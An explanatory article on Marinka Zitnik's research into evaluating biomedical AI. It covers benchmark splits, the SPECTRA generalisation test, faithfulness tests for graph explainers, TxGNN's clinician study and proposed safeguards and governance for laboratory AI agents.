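# Marinka Zitnik on reliability, evaluation and trust in biomedical AI

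## Zitnik's case for testing biomedical AI before it is used

Marinka Zitnik is an associate professor at Harvard Medical School in biomedical informatics, which applies computing to biological and medical data. Her laboratory builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for drug discovery, molecular biology and treatment decisions. She has a doctorate in computer science from the University of Ljubljana and did postdoctoral research at Stanford University. Her Zitnik Lab profile page, *Marinka Zitnik*, also lists posts at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, and at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre.

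In interviews and in papers with colleagues, Zitnik argues that laboratories and clinics should put biomedical AI systems through demanding tests before relying on them. Her argument draws on a few concepts from machine learning.

### Basic concepts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare models. Suppose the task is to predict whether a drug molecule binds to a protein, and laboratories have measured 10,000 such pairs. In a train-test split, the model learns from, say, 8,000 pairs, and researchers keep back the other 2,000 to test it. They use the score on those 2,000 to estimate how well the model will perform on molecules that nobody has measured yet.

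A model's performance on measured molecules indicates how well it will do on unmeasured ones only if the two groups are similar. Often they are not, because drug discovery aims to find something new. This difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift, and researchers call the later data out-of-distribution. Distribution shift also occurs in medicine when a model learns from one hospital's records and is then used on another hospital's older or sicker patients.

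An explanation is an account of why a model gave its answer, such as a list of the genes that most influenced the answer or a written series of steps. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually drove the prediction. It can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it makes sense to a biologist but has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that is right 80 times in 100 but always states 99% confidence is fairly accurate but badly calibrated. A doctor who believes the 99% will skip checks that one answer in five needed. If half of all patients respond to a drug, a model that gives every patient a 50% chance of responding is well calibrated but doesn't help a doctor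 choose whom to treat.

### Why a good score is not enough

Zitnik's argument starts from the claim that benchmark scores overstate how well models perform in use. Harvard Medical School's *Maha News 02-03-26* (2026), a news item from her department, reports that she and her colleagues are studying why very few of the thousands of medical AI models built so far have reached clinics. That alone does not show that the scores are misleading, since cost and regulation also keep products out of hospitals.

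BRIDGE, a benchmark from outside the lab, provides more direct evidence. The hospital group Mass General Brigham built it from health records, case reports and consultations between patients and physicians. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), top models can score about 92 on medical exams but reach only 44.8% on BRIDGE's tasks. The two figures come from different kinds of task, so the gap is not a clean measure of distribution shift. But a hospital would learn rather little from a model's exam score about how the model reads a patient's notes.

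A wrong prediction can lead a laboratory team to spend months testing a molecule or gene that does nothing. In a clinic, it can mean that a patient receives a harmful drug or misses a useful one.

Benchmark accuracy cannot be the only test if models score high and their mistakes have serious consequences. Zitnik's lab developed SPECTRA to test performance on unfamiliar data. The method scores a model repeatedly as the test examples become less similar to the training examples. The lab also tests whether a model's answers depend on the biological data it receives, whether its stated confidence is justified, and whether it makes contextual errors, meaning answers that are medically reasonable in general but wrong for the specialty, place or patient in question.

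But testing takes time, and the delay harms patients who have no treatment. NEJM AI's *Bridging AI and Biology to Tackle Medicine's Hardest Problems* (2026), the summary of a podcast interview with Zitnik, says that most patients with rare diseases have no approved treatment and that conventional drug development is very slow. The case for testing is therefore strongest where a mistake would be hard to detect or undo, and weaker where a scientist can easily review the output before anyone acts on it.

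Zitnik made the same case in everyday language in *A Biomedical Researcher on AI's Promises and Pitfalls*, an interview for Harvard Medical School's magazine (Pesheva, 2024). She said one common mistake is to think AI is infallible. Weak data or a weak algorithm produces a weak system that may be biased or wrong, so people have to supervise it closely and keep improving it. She also addressed the criticism that AI is a "black box" that nobody can understand or trust. She said this is true of some models but not of the whole field, because researchers are designing models whose decisions people can more easily understand and verify.

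Zitnik's greatest fear was that developers might go for "low-hanging fruit", the diseases about which medicine already has plenty of data and knowledge. Larger datasets would then accumulate for those same diseases, and health inequalities would grow. An accuracy test can easily miss this problem, because a model could score very well on a benchmark of well-studied diseases without helping patients with other diseases. The choice of benchmark therefore matters as much as the result. In the podcast interview, she called for biologists and machine-learning researchers to build benchmarks together, so that models address problems that matter to patients.

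### AI agents and their errors

The stakes are higher when a system acts on its own predictions, as AI agents do. An agent plans steps, calls tools such as databases or laboratory robots, and acts on the results. The lab's main statement on agents is *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a perspective article in *Cell* that Zitnik conceived and directed. It sorts agents into four levels by their ability to form hypotheses, run experiments and reason about the results. The weakest ability sets the level, so an agent with Level 3 skill in experiments and Level 2 skill in the other two areas counts as Level 2.

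| Level | Role of the AI | What it does, with an example from genetics or cell biology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tool, no agent | Scientists form a hypothesis from a model's output, as when researchers used AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to work out what the little-known protein DONSON does |
| 1 | Research assistant | Scientists set the hypothesis and the tasks; the agent writes and runs the code that searches many genomes for variants associated with a trait |
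| 2 | Collaborator | Scientist and agent refine the hypothesis together; the agent works out which patients with a genetic epilepsy a drug might help, then tests the prediction in laboratory studies |
| 3 | Scientist | The agent goes beyond earlier research; it helps to start new study groups and invents statistical methods for finding the variants that cause a trait |

In 2024 Gao and colleagues found several Level 1 agents but judged that nobody had yet built one at Level 2 or 3. That judgement is now out of date. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in 2026, reports laboratory support for an AI system's hypotheses in three areas: new uses for existing drugs, new targets for treatment, and a mechanism by which genes move between bacteria. Scientists refine ideas with Co-Scientist by giving it feedback in ordinary language, which comes close to the Level 2 description,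 at least for hypotheses.

Other systems work with less supervision. ICML's *AI for Science*, the abstract for a workshop at a large machine-learning conference, says the system Kosmos finds and pursues questions without human guidance. It also warns that without shared definitions and good benchmarks "we cannot separate marketing from milestones". Scripps AI Enablement's *The autonomous AI scientist landscape* tracks 65 such systems and finds that chemistry and materials science are ahead in running the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment to analysis. Cancer research is less advanced, and in June 2026 the American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* described the field's agents as "still-nascent".

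The perspective's account of how agents fail has held up better than its survey of existing agents. Gao and colleagues list invented facts, reasoning errors, systematic biases and plans that fail when an agent has to use tools or equipment. They trace much of this to training. A language model learns to predict the next word, so it does best on questions, answers and tasks that were common in its training data and worse on unusual variants. This is another example of distribution shift. A small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. The agents were also overconfident because they did not detect gaps in their own knowledge.

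These problems get worse when agents work in sequence, because one agent passes a small mistake to the next, which builds on it. Gao and colleagues call this compounding errors. If each of 20 steps is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and no mistake is corrected, the whole chain is right only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Such a system would still score 95% on a benchmark of single questions. The 36% figure is only an illustration, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

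Gao and colleagues propose catching errors with checks inside and outside the system. Agents within the system assess their own status and actions, and an evaluating agent traces a bad result back to the step that caused it. Separate models outside the system watch for anomalies and distribution shift. The internal checks don't fit well with the diagnosis, since an agent that cannot detect the gaps in its knowledge is a poor judge of its own work. The system therefore has to rely more on the external checks, which also need testing.

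### Evaluation, safeguards and governance

Gao and colleagues want AI agents to be evaluated not only for accuracy but also for ethics, regulatory compliance and how well they fit into the way a laboratory works. They warn that existing tests may measure how well an agent has learned to use particular software rather than whether its results hold in the real world. Mutation, evolution and changing environments also alter the biological systems under study, so a model trained on a fixed dataset can go out of date. Laboratories use different cell lines, doses and time points, which makes it hard to compare agents that plan experiments.

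Companies may update the AI tools inside an agent without telling users, so a researcher who repeats last year's analysis may get a different result without knowing that the tool has changed. One recommendation is to adopt two practices from software development: public change logs, which list every alteration, and version control, which lets users identify the exact version they ran. The lab has since worked on record-keeping in hospitals. Zitnik Lab (2026) describes MedLog, an open protocol for logging each event in which a medical AI system takes part, which its developers tested in four pilots in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam.

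Gao and colleagues want developers to restrict an early agent's "action space", the set of things it can do, and they compare this with the staged introduction of self-driving cars. They also recommend sandboxes, closed environments in which agents can fail and learn harmlessly, and a check of every action plan before an agent carries it out. They worry that an agent with access to a well-stocked laboratory might mix volatile substances because it misread a request, or that poorly maintained equipment could contaminate a safe procedure with nobody nearby to notice.

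Gao and colleagues write that restricting the actions an agent can take would eliminate the chance of catastrophe, such as a decision that leads to deaths. That seems too strong for medicine, because an agent that can only give advice can still give bad advice to a doctor who follows it. Gao and colleagues also write that scientists may rely too heavily on agents that only talk, and let their own expertise decline.

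For governance, Gao and colleagues propose that expert committees define ethical and technical standards for evaluation. Regulators can then use these standards to write concrete rules, such as how much human oversight an agent needs. Gao and colleagues prefer public and non-profit bodies for this work, and want the standards to be as international as possible so that developers cannot move the risk to a country with weak rules.

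### Ambition, and the turn to verification

Zitnik combines this caution with high expectations for AI. Her greatest hope, she told Pesheva, is for AI systems that eventually make major discoveries, "the type worthy of a Nobel Prize". She also hoped that humans would remain part of the process, with AI analysing large datasets and doing repetitive work to the benefit of human creativity. In her keynote abstract for a 2025 ICLR workshop, *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with "AI Scientists"*, she looks forward to systems that can eventually "learn and innovate on their own". She also leads Cancer Grand Challenges' *Biologia Ex Machina*, a team that proposes an AI co-scientist to generate hypotheses about cancer and test them by experiment.

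The two wishes conflict somewhat, because people's role becomes less clear as an agent gets better at innovating alone. The 2024 perspective gives only a general answer, that scientists working with the most advanced agents would shift from operational tasks to ideas and management.

The lab's 2026 writing is more definite. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review that the lab announced in August, concerns the cycle in which a hypothesis leads to an experiment and the result leads to a better hypothesis. Several AI scientists have produced findings that laboratories confirmed, but the review describes the full cycle as "still often anecdotal". To explain why, it compares biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, often immediately, so a method can generate huge numbers of candidates and discard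 the bad ones. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. An agent must learn from sparse, late and noisy feedback, and testing a bad hypothesis uses up an experiment that could have tested a better one.

In the review's division of labour, the AI continuously compares hypotheses with the accumulating results and records which hypothesis led to each result, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. This gives scientists more control over that choice than the "self-driving" laboratory Gao and colleagues described in 2024, in which agents improve the whole workflow under scientists' broad direction, without oversight of each step. The difference may reflect a change of mind or just a more precise account of the near future, but autonomous discovery remains the ambition.

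An independent survey supports the emphasis on experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) separates agents that rely on a model's evaluation to accept an output, such as the chemistry agent ChemCrow, from agents whose proposals are tested in a laboratory. It rates laboratory testing as the stronger check.

The lab's workshop at NeurIPS 2026, another large machine-learning conference, is entirely about verification. In the abstract, *AI for Science*, the organisers write that the ability to generate scientific outputs is growing faster than the ability to verify them, and they ask what counts as sufficient evidence for action when the truth is "expensive, delayed, incomplete, or unavailable". This goes beyond the concerns of 2024 in one respect, because a benchmark needs known answers and a new hypothesis does not have one yet. The organisers therefore include "imperfect simulators and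 surrogate verifiers" among their topics, meaning programs that replace an experiment that would be too slow or too expensive. Such a program may itself be a model trained on limited data, in which case it needs the same tests as the system it checks.

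## Shared benchmarks and tests on unfamiliar data

Zitnik calls for shared benchmarks because machine-learning researchers and biologists often work separately. She thinks this has limited AI's impact, according to NEJM AI's summary of the January 2026 podcast. Biologists know which predictions would change an experiment or a treatment, and machine-learning researchers can turn such a question into a dataset, a train-test split and a score. Programmers with no laboratory experience can then try to beat the best result.

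### Therapeutics Data Commons and CURE-Bench

Zitnik was building shared benchmarks years before that interview. She led the multi-institution team that launched Therapeutics Data Commons, an open-access platform. It was meant to give researchers more realistic datasets, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Can AI Transform the Way We Discover New Drugs*. The 2021 paper that introduced it, *Therapeutics Data Commons*, lists 66 datasets for 22 learning tasks, such as predicting whether a drug binds to a protein or whether a molecule is toxic.

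The platform offers several ways to split the data. A random split is the easiest for a model, because near-copies of a training molecule can end up in the test set. A scaffold split puts all molecules with the same core structure in the same set, either training or test, so the model is tested on new families of molecules. A cold-start split keeps a drug or protein out of the training data. A temporal split trains the model on older measurements and tests it on newer ones, which is close to how a drug company would use the model.

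The lab also ran a public competition in 2025, *CURE-Bench*, which tests how AI models reason about drug treatment, such as when recommending a therapy. The lab created it because existing benchmarks, mostly sets of questions and answers, did not test this reasoning in realistic treatment decisions. Zitnik Lab's *CUREBench* (2025) reports 1,622 entrants, 398 teams and 3,383 submissions, with more than 8.4 million reasoning traces. These figures measure participation and don't show whether the winning systems would help patients.

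Xie and Zhang (2025) report in *CureAgent* that they took second place in the track for agents that use tools, with 83.8% accuracy in the second phase. They combined TxAgent, an agent for treatment questions, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, a general model, reached 81.3% with only a search tool, 2.5 percentage points below their more elaborate design.

### How SPECTRA works

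Testing a model on one train-test split measures its accuracy at only one level of similarity between the training and test data. The model may do much worse on data that are only slightly less similar. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore designed SPECTRA, described in *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, to test models across a range of splits.

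The researcher first chooses a "spectral property", a feature of the samples that probably affects how well a model generalises. For a dataset of different proteins, Ektefaie and colleagues use sequence similarity, and count two proteins as sharing the property if more than 30% of their aligned positions match. Nearly all mutated versions of a single gene would meet that threshold, so in a dataset of those, two samples share the property if they have at least one mutation in common.

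The researcher then builds a graph in which each sample is a point and a line joins any two samples that share the property. An algorithm goes through the samples in random order. It keeps the first sample and deletes each of its neighbours with a probability called the spectral parameter, then does the same with the next sample still in the graph. If the parameter is 0, the algorithm deletes nothing, which gives an ordinary random split. If the parameter is 1, it deletes every neighbour, so no two of the remaining samples share the property. It then puts 80% of the remaining samples in the training set and 20% in the test set.

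Suppose there are six tuberculosis samples, A to F. A and B share one mutation, B and C share another, C and D a third, and E and F a fourth. The algorithm goes through them in the random order B, E, D, A, F, C. At a parameter of 1, it keeps B and deletes A and C, keeps E and deletes F, and keeps D. At 0.5, it tosses a coin for each deletion. Suppose it deletes A but leaves C when it reaches B, leaves F when it reaches E, and deletes C when it reaches D. The table gives one possible split for each setting. With so few samples, the 80:20 ratio can't be exact.

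| Spectral parameter | Samples left | Training set | Test set | Test samples that share a mutation with the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, D, E | C, F | 2 of 2 |
| 0.5 | B, D, E, F | D, E | B, F | 1 of 2 |
| 1 | B, D, E | B, D | E | 0 of 1 |

The last column shows the cross-split overlap, the share of test samples that resemble training samples in the chosen property. It falls from 100% to 50% to 0%, and half of the data are lost in the process.

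Ektefaie and colleagues use 21 values of the spectral parameter, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They make three splits at each value with different random seeds, since chance affects which samples are kept. They train and test the model on every split, plot its scores against the parameter, and use the area under the curve to measure how well it generalises. Because the parameter runs from 0 to 1, the area equals the average score over that range.

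This takes 63 training runs for each model on each dataset, so comparing eight models on five datasets would take 2,520 runs. Ektefaie and colleagues accept this, arguing that evaluation deserves as much computation as training and should not be an afterthought. For a foundation model, the 63 runs cover only the last stage of training, because repeating the pretraining, the long first stage on broad data, 63 times would take too much computation.

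### What the curves showed

The study covered 19 models and 18 datasets, and began with the splits that researchers already used. In TAPE, a widely used protein benchmark, one standard split for predicting a protein's fold had 97% overlap, so nearly every test protein had a relative in the training data. On another TAPE split, with 71% overlap, the accuracy of two neural networks was 50% lower. A split of protein–drug pairs by date still had 76% overlap, because newly measured molecules often resemble old ones.

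The team then drew full curves for eight models on up to five datasets, and every model got worse as overlap fell. One task was to predict whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the antibiotic rifampicin. A model's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen resistant sample above a randomly chosen susceptible one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The score for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, fell from above 0.9 to 0.5.

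The fall occurs because that model's only inputs are the mutations found in the training samples, so it makes the same prediction for every test sample that has none of them. Its average over the whole curve was still 0.86, which seems good, so a researcher who looked only at the area under the curve would miss the sharp drop at the end.

Models that use the whole sequence did better. A convolutional neural network, which detects short patterns, stayed above 0.7 at minimal overlap for rifampicin and for pyrazinamide, another tuberculosis drug. So did ESM2, a protein language model trained on a database with more than 60 million clusters of sequences. Ektefaie and colleagues take such results as evidence against the common belief that models can only handle sequences similar to their training data. No model was best on all tasks.

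The result also depends heavily on the task. ESM2's area was 0.91 for predicting rifampicin resistance but 0.26 for predicting how mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference because the two tasks use different measures. Random guessing gets 0.5 on the first measure and about 0 on the second, which is a rank correlation.

Ektefaie and colleagues found that ESM2 did better on datasets whose proteins resembled more of its pretraining data, with a rank correlation of 0.9 over five datasets. Five datasets is a small sample, and the mixed measures could explain some of the pattern, since all three tuberculosis tasks use the measure with the higher floor. But the team found the same correlation for four other protein models on five further datasets. A protein absent from the training split can therefore still resemble a foundation model's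 pretraining data. Such resemblance can't fully explain the good tuberculosis results, because the convolutional network also stayed above 0.7 without pretraining.

### The lesson from tuberculosis tests

Rifampicin resistance comes from mutations in a stretch of 81 DNA letters in one gene. A few of these mutations are very common, and many others are rare worldwide but more frequent in certain regions. Simple models scored well because most samples carry the common mutations, and those scores supported the development of commercial genetic tests for resistance. Health workers later learned that the tests misclassified resistance in large groups of patients in particular areas.

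Ektefaie and colleagues argue that SPECTRA could have given a more realistic picture before anyone used the tests. Its curve would have shown that accuracy depended on the common mutations, which is a good reason to collect samples from more places before selling a test. But this argument is made in hindsight, and a health ministry could not have identified the regions at risk from the curve alone.

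### Evolutionary trees

ESM2's dependence on familiar proteins raises the question of what protein language models learn about biology. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that Zitnik and Farhat co-authored, found that the models were good at filling in missing parts of a sequence but consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees, which show which proteins descend from a common ancestor. This result goes against the common assumption among researchers that the models pick up evolutionary relationships by training on huge collections of sequences that evolution produced.

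By October 2025, the conclusion had narrowed and the title had changed to *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*. In standard usage, the model turns each protein into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers use the distance between two embeddings to judge how closely the proteins are related. Ektefaie and colleagues tried this with the original models and with models given further training.

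However, Tule, Foley and Bodén (2025), in *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?*, compared protein language models with conventional tree-building methods on 114 sets of related proteins and found that the two generally agreed. The largest ESM2 model tended to do best. Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022), in *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, found detailed evolutionary information in the attention weights of a model that reads many related proteins at once. Attention weights are the numbers that determine how much each part of the input influences the others.

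So some models may well contain the information even when distances between embeddings do not reveal it. The narrower title fits this evidence better than the first one. The warning is the same for biologists who use embeddings in the standard way.

To address the weakness the benchmark exposed, the lab built Phyla, a model that reads several sequences together and learns from 3,000 evolutionary trees. In the later version of the paper, Phyla beat the next-best protein language model by 9% at rebuilding trees and by 23% at grouping species. In the first preprint, the margins were 13% and 10%. Conventional methods that first align the sequences are still more accurate than Phyla, though slower.

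### Choosing the property

SPECTRA's results depend on the property the user picks. If the property has little to do with the task, the curve may stay flat and make a weak model look reliable. A reader from the research company Arcadia Science commented on the preprint of *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* that they were still confused about what a spectral property was after the paragraph that introduced the term. Another comment asked for better documentation of how to use SPECTRA in different cases.

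The method offers some warning when the chosen property is a bad one. Ektefaie and colleagues recommend looking for another if scores vary widely between splits with the same spectral parameter, or if a model improves as overlap falls. They noticed the first sign in the convolutional network's rifampicin scores and suspected that the position of the mutations mattered. To check, they compared the range of positions in the training and test sets, adding the differences at each end. If the training mutations lie between positions 1 and 15 and the test mutations between 10 and 23, for example, the differences are 9 and 8, for a total of 17.

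The network did worse when this number was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.51 at a spectral parameter of 0.9, but ESM2 did not. This is probably because the network processes 12 positions at a time and ESM2 processes 512. For resistance tests, the result suggests that models should process longer stretches of DNA. But the team could find the second property only because biologists already knew where rifampicin resistance arises.

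A wrong or incomplete choice can also go unnoticed. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026) examines PROTACs, drug molecules that cause a cell to destroy a chosen protein. On random splits, a simple model scored 0.902, on the same scale as the rifampicin results. A sweep modelled on SPECTRA then limited how similar the training and test molecules could be, and the score was 0.898 at the loosest limit. When the test used target proteins absent from training, the score dropped to 0.668. A curve based only on the molecules would not show some of that drop, because the protein changes too. At the sweep's strictest limits, some test sets also had no molecules and others had at most four.

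### Comparison with other splits

Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, compared SPECTRA with three common ways of splitting small-molecule data: random splits, scaffold splits and UMAP splits, which group similar molecules into clusters and use one cluster as the test set. They used eight datasets and measured overlap as the average chemical similarity between training and test molecules, which differs slightly from the measure in the 2024 paper.

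On three of the eight datasets, scaffold and UMAP splits had about as much overlap between training and test data as random splits. On all eight, the three common methods covered only the fifth of SPECTRA's range where the test data most resemble the training data. Scaffold splits can fail because changing one atom in a ring may put two nearly identical molecules into different groups. This is a problem for the many benchmarks that rely on scaffold splits, including Therapeutics Data Commons. Scaffold splits are still useful, but researchers should measure and report the overlap.

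Reimer and colleagues also object to the usual practice of calling a split hard because models score badly on it. A model that generalised perfectly would score well on every split, so every split would look easy. Measuring difficulty by overlap avoids this circularity because overlap does not depend on the model.

Their comparison of scores is less convincing than their comparison of overlap. For both scaffold and UMAP splits, scores differed significantly from those on random splits in only 5 of 34 combinations of model and dataset. But they made just five splits of each kind. If each split contributes one score, a rank test corrected for 34 comparisons can't reach significance, no matter how large the difference is. One model's score fell from 0.87 on random splits to 0.59 on UMAP splits, and this drop was not counted as significant.

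SPECTRA's most serious technical problem, which the study also identifies, is probably that lower overlap means fewer samples, as in the six-sample example above. A score may therefore fall because the test molecules are less familiar or because the model has had less data to learn from. Comparisons between models remain reasonably fair because they all use the same splits, although a model that needs a lot of data may be at a disadvantage. The slope of a single model's curve is harder to interpret. Researchers could separate the two causes by also training the model on random samples of the same reduced size.

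### Newer models

The 2024 results describe models that are now at least two years old, so they should not be read as scores for current systems. In *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to intensive-care records. They used SPECTRA splits to test CLEF, a method from Zitnik's lab for predicting how a patient's laboratory results will change after treatment. On one of the two hospital datasets, the performance of two models with CLEF stayed stable as the test patients became less similar to the training patients, while the same models without CLEF got much worse.

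Reimer and colleagues tested Chemprop, a modern neural network for chemistry, and its scores fell on all eight datasets as the overlap between training and test data decreased. They left pretrained models for later work. Nobody seems to have published SPECTRA curves for newer protein language models such as ESM3. Larger pretraining datasets might make these models more reliable on rare proteins, or might just contain more proteins similar to those in the test sets. Curves that also accounted for the pretraining data would help distinguish between these explanations.

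### Tests for a stated use

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specification*, start from how a model is used rather than from its data. Of the more than 50 biomedical foundation models they examined, about 32% had no robustness assessment and another 32% had a very limited one. The most common evidence developers gave was consistent performance across several datasets. Xian and colleagues consider this insufficient because how the datasets are related is generally unknown.

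Xian and colleagues propose that developers list the situations a model must handle and write a small number of tests for each. For a chatbot that advises on over-the-counter medicines, the list includes drug interactions, missing patient information, typing errors and requests for prescription drugs. For a system that drafts reports on MRI scans, it includes scanners from the ten leading manufacturers and common image faults. They criticise tests that alter data within a fixed mathematical distance, because the altered examples may never occur in practice.

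Part of that criticism doesn't apply to SPECTRA, because it uses real samples. But it gives equal weight to every setting from 0 to 1, and a hospital has no reason to do the same. If the hospital's patients closely resemble those in the training data, the far end of the curve matters little. A hospital or regulator can act more easily on a list of situations, though the list covers only the failures that somebody anticipated.

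The two approaches work better together. The makers of a tuberculosis test could name the countries where they intend to sell it, measure how much the mutations there differ from those in their training data, and use the curve to estimate accuracy at that level of difference. They would still need samples from those countries to confirm the estimate.

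## Checking explanations and whether models use their biological inputs

A model can score well on unfamiliar data without scientists knowing what its answers depend on. Zitnik has worked on this problem since at least 2019, first on software for explaining a model's predictions and then on tests of whether the explanations are faithful.

### GNNExplainer

Much biological data takes the form of a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes may be atoms joined by chemical bonds, or drugs, genes and diseases joined by known relationships. A graph neural network makes a prediction about a node by collecting information from its neighbours, then from their neighbours, and so on. One prediction can therefore depend on a large part of the graph, and the output does not show which part mattered.

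Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, a paper that Zitnik co-authored, proposed a way to find the small part that best accounts for a prediction. It looks for the part Gₛ that maximises this quantity:

MI(Y, (Gₛ, Xₛ)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = Gₛ, X = Xₛ)

Y is the predicted label, and Xₛ is the features of the nodes in Gₛ, such as which element each atom is. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the model gives one label all the probability. MI, the mutual information, is how much uncertainty about the label falls when the model is given Gₛ and Xₛ. H(Y) is constant because the model is already trained, so maximising MI means minimising the last term. GNNExplainer therefore searches for the part of the graph that, as the model's only input, gives the least uncertain prediction. A limit on the size of Gₛ keeps the explanation short.

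Even a modest graph has too many parts to test one by one, so GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1. It adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the label the model predicted, then drops the edges with low weights. Ying and colleagues tested it on 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. It picked out carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already knew to be mutagenic. On artificial graphs whose labels depended on planted patterns, it was on average 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives at finding those patterns.

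An explanation that agrees with known chemistry is plausible, but the model may have relied on something else in those molecules. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a weakness in methods that search for the part of a graph that explains a prediction. The search is guided only by the prediction, so it can select a part that leads to the same prediction as the whole graph but for a different reason.

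### Testing the explainers

In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) compared seven explanation methods with random choices on nine datasets. To measure unfaithfulness, they gave the model only the quarter of the edges or features that an explanation ranked highest and recorded how much its prediction changed, so lower scores are better. On a graph of borrowers, GNNExplainer scored 0.021 and randomly chosen edges scored 0.020. On a graph of scientific papers, the scores were 0.430 and 0.431. Random edges had the best score on most of the datasets.

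The problem may lie in the measure as well as the explainers. If a model relies mainly on a borrower's own features, it hardly matters which edges remain, so any choice scores well. This may well have happened with the borrowers, since random edges moved the prediction so little. It can't explain the result for scientific papers, where the edges clearly mattered and another method that selects edges, PGExplainer, did better than chance with a score of 0.338.

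*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) then introduced GraphXAI, a software library for testing explainers. It includes a generator of artificial graphs in which the correct explanation is known. The generator is designed to avoid three problems with earlier datasets of this kind: a label could have more than one valid explanation, the model could have learned a different explanation from the one on record, or the correct explanation could be so easy that a random guess found it.

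GraphXAI measures an explanation's accuracy by comparing it with the known answer. It divides the number of items in both by the number in at least one of them. Suppose five bonds make a molecule toxic, and an explainer selects four bonds, three of them correct. The explainer selected one wrong bond and missed two, so its accuracy is 3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. If several explanations are valid, GraphXAI compares the explainer's output with each and uses the highest score.

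Measuring faithfulness doesn't require a known correct explanation. Unfaithfulness is 1 − exp(−KL), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the model predicts a 90% chance of toxicity from the whole molecule, but only 60% from the four selected bonds alone. KL is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, and unfaithfulness is about 0.20. To measure stability, GraphXAI makes tiny changes to the graph that leave the model's behaviour the same, and records the largest resulting change in the explanation.

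None of the eight explainers in the study did well on every measure. They did worst when the correct explanation was large, with an average unfaithfulness of 0.75, and they were less faithful on real molecules than on artificial graphs. This is a problem for biology, where a mechanism can easily involve many genes. But the unfaithfulness measure probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. A model trained on whole graphs faces a distribution shift when given only a fragment, and its prediction may change for that reason alone.

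### TxGNN and its study with clinicians

TxGNN predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease, including diseases with no approved drug. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, trained it on a knowledge graph, a network of recorded medical facts that covers 17,080 diseases and 7,957 drugs. To explain a prediction, TxGNN uses a method called GraphMask to score each edge's importance between 0 and 1, and shows the important edges as paths from the disease to the drug. For example, for a rare disorder in which the body retains too much water, the path runs from the disorder to the gene AVPR2, then to congestive heart failure, then to the gene NPR1, and finally to amyl nitrite, which targets NPR1.

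Huang and colleagues tested whether TxGNN's explanations were faithful by removing edges. When they kept only the edges with an importance above 0.5, about 15% of the total, TxGNN's score fell from 0.890 to 0.886, where 1 is perfect. When they removed those edges and kept the rest, it fell to 0.628. The selected edges therefore carry most of the information TxGNN uses. This result is an average, though, and a faithful path can still be weak evidence that a drug works. For example, TxGNN's explanation for using the acne drug tretinoin in a connective tissue disease includes albumin, a blood protein that carries many drugs.

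The team also asked five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists to judge 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct.

| Average result | Prediction alone | Prediction with paths |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 54.2% | 79.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.38 | 3.54 |
| Time per prediction | 18 seconds | 58 seconds |

A participant who accepted all 16 predictions would have been right 75% of the time. The experts who saw paths did only slightly better than that, assuming the share of wrong predictions was the same with and without paths. The paths may have improved accuracy by helping experts recognise good predictions, or only by making them more willing to agree. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often they accepted one of the four wrong predictions, which is the important figure for safety. Huang and colleagues call the study a small pilot and write that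 any predicted drug would need extensive screening.

### Four tests of biological reasoning models

Biological reasoning models are language models that also receive biological data. They write out their reasoning, which seems to make separate explainers unnecessary. Often a foundation model first converts a DNA or protein sequence into lists of numbers, called a representation, and the language model receives this along with text about the gene or protein. A high benchmark score doesn't show that the representation was useful, since the text may be enough to answer the question.

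*When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and colleagues, 2026), which Zitnik co-authored, examined six of these models with four tests. The project is also known as BioMirage.

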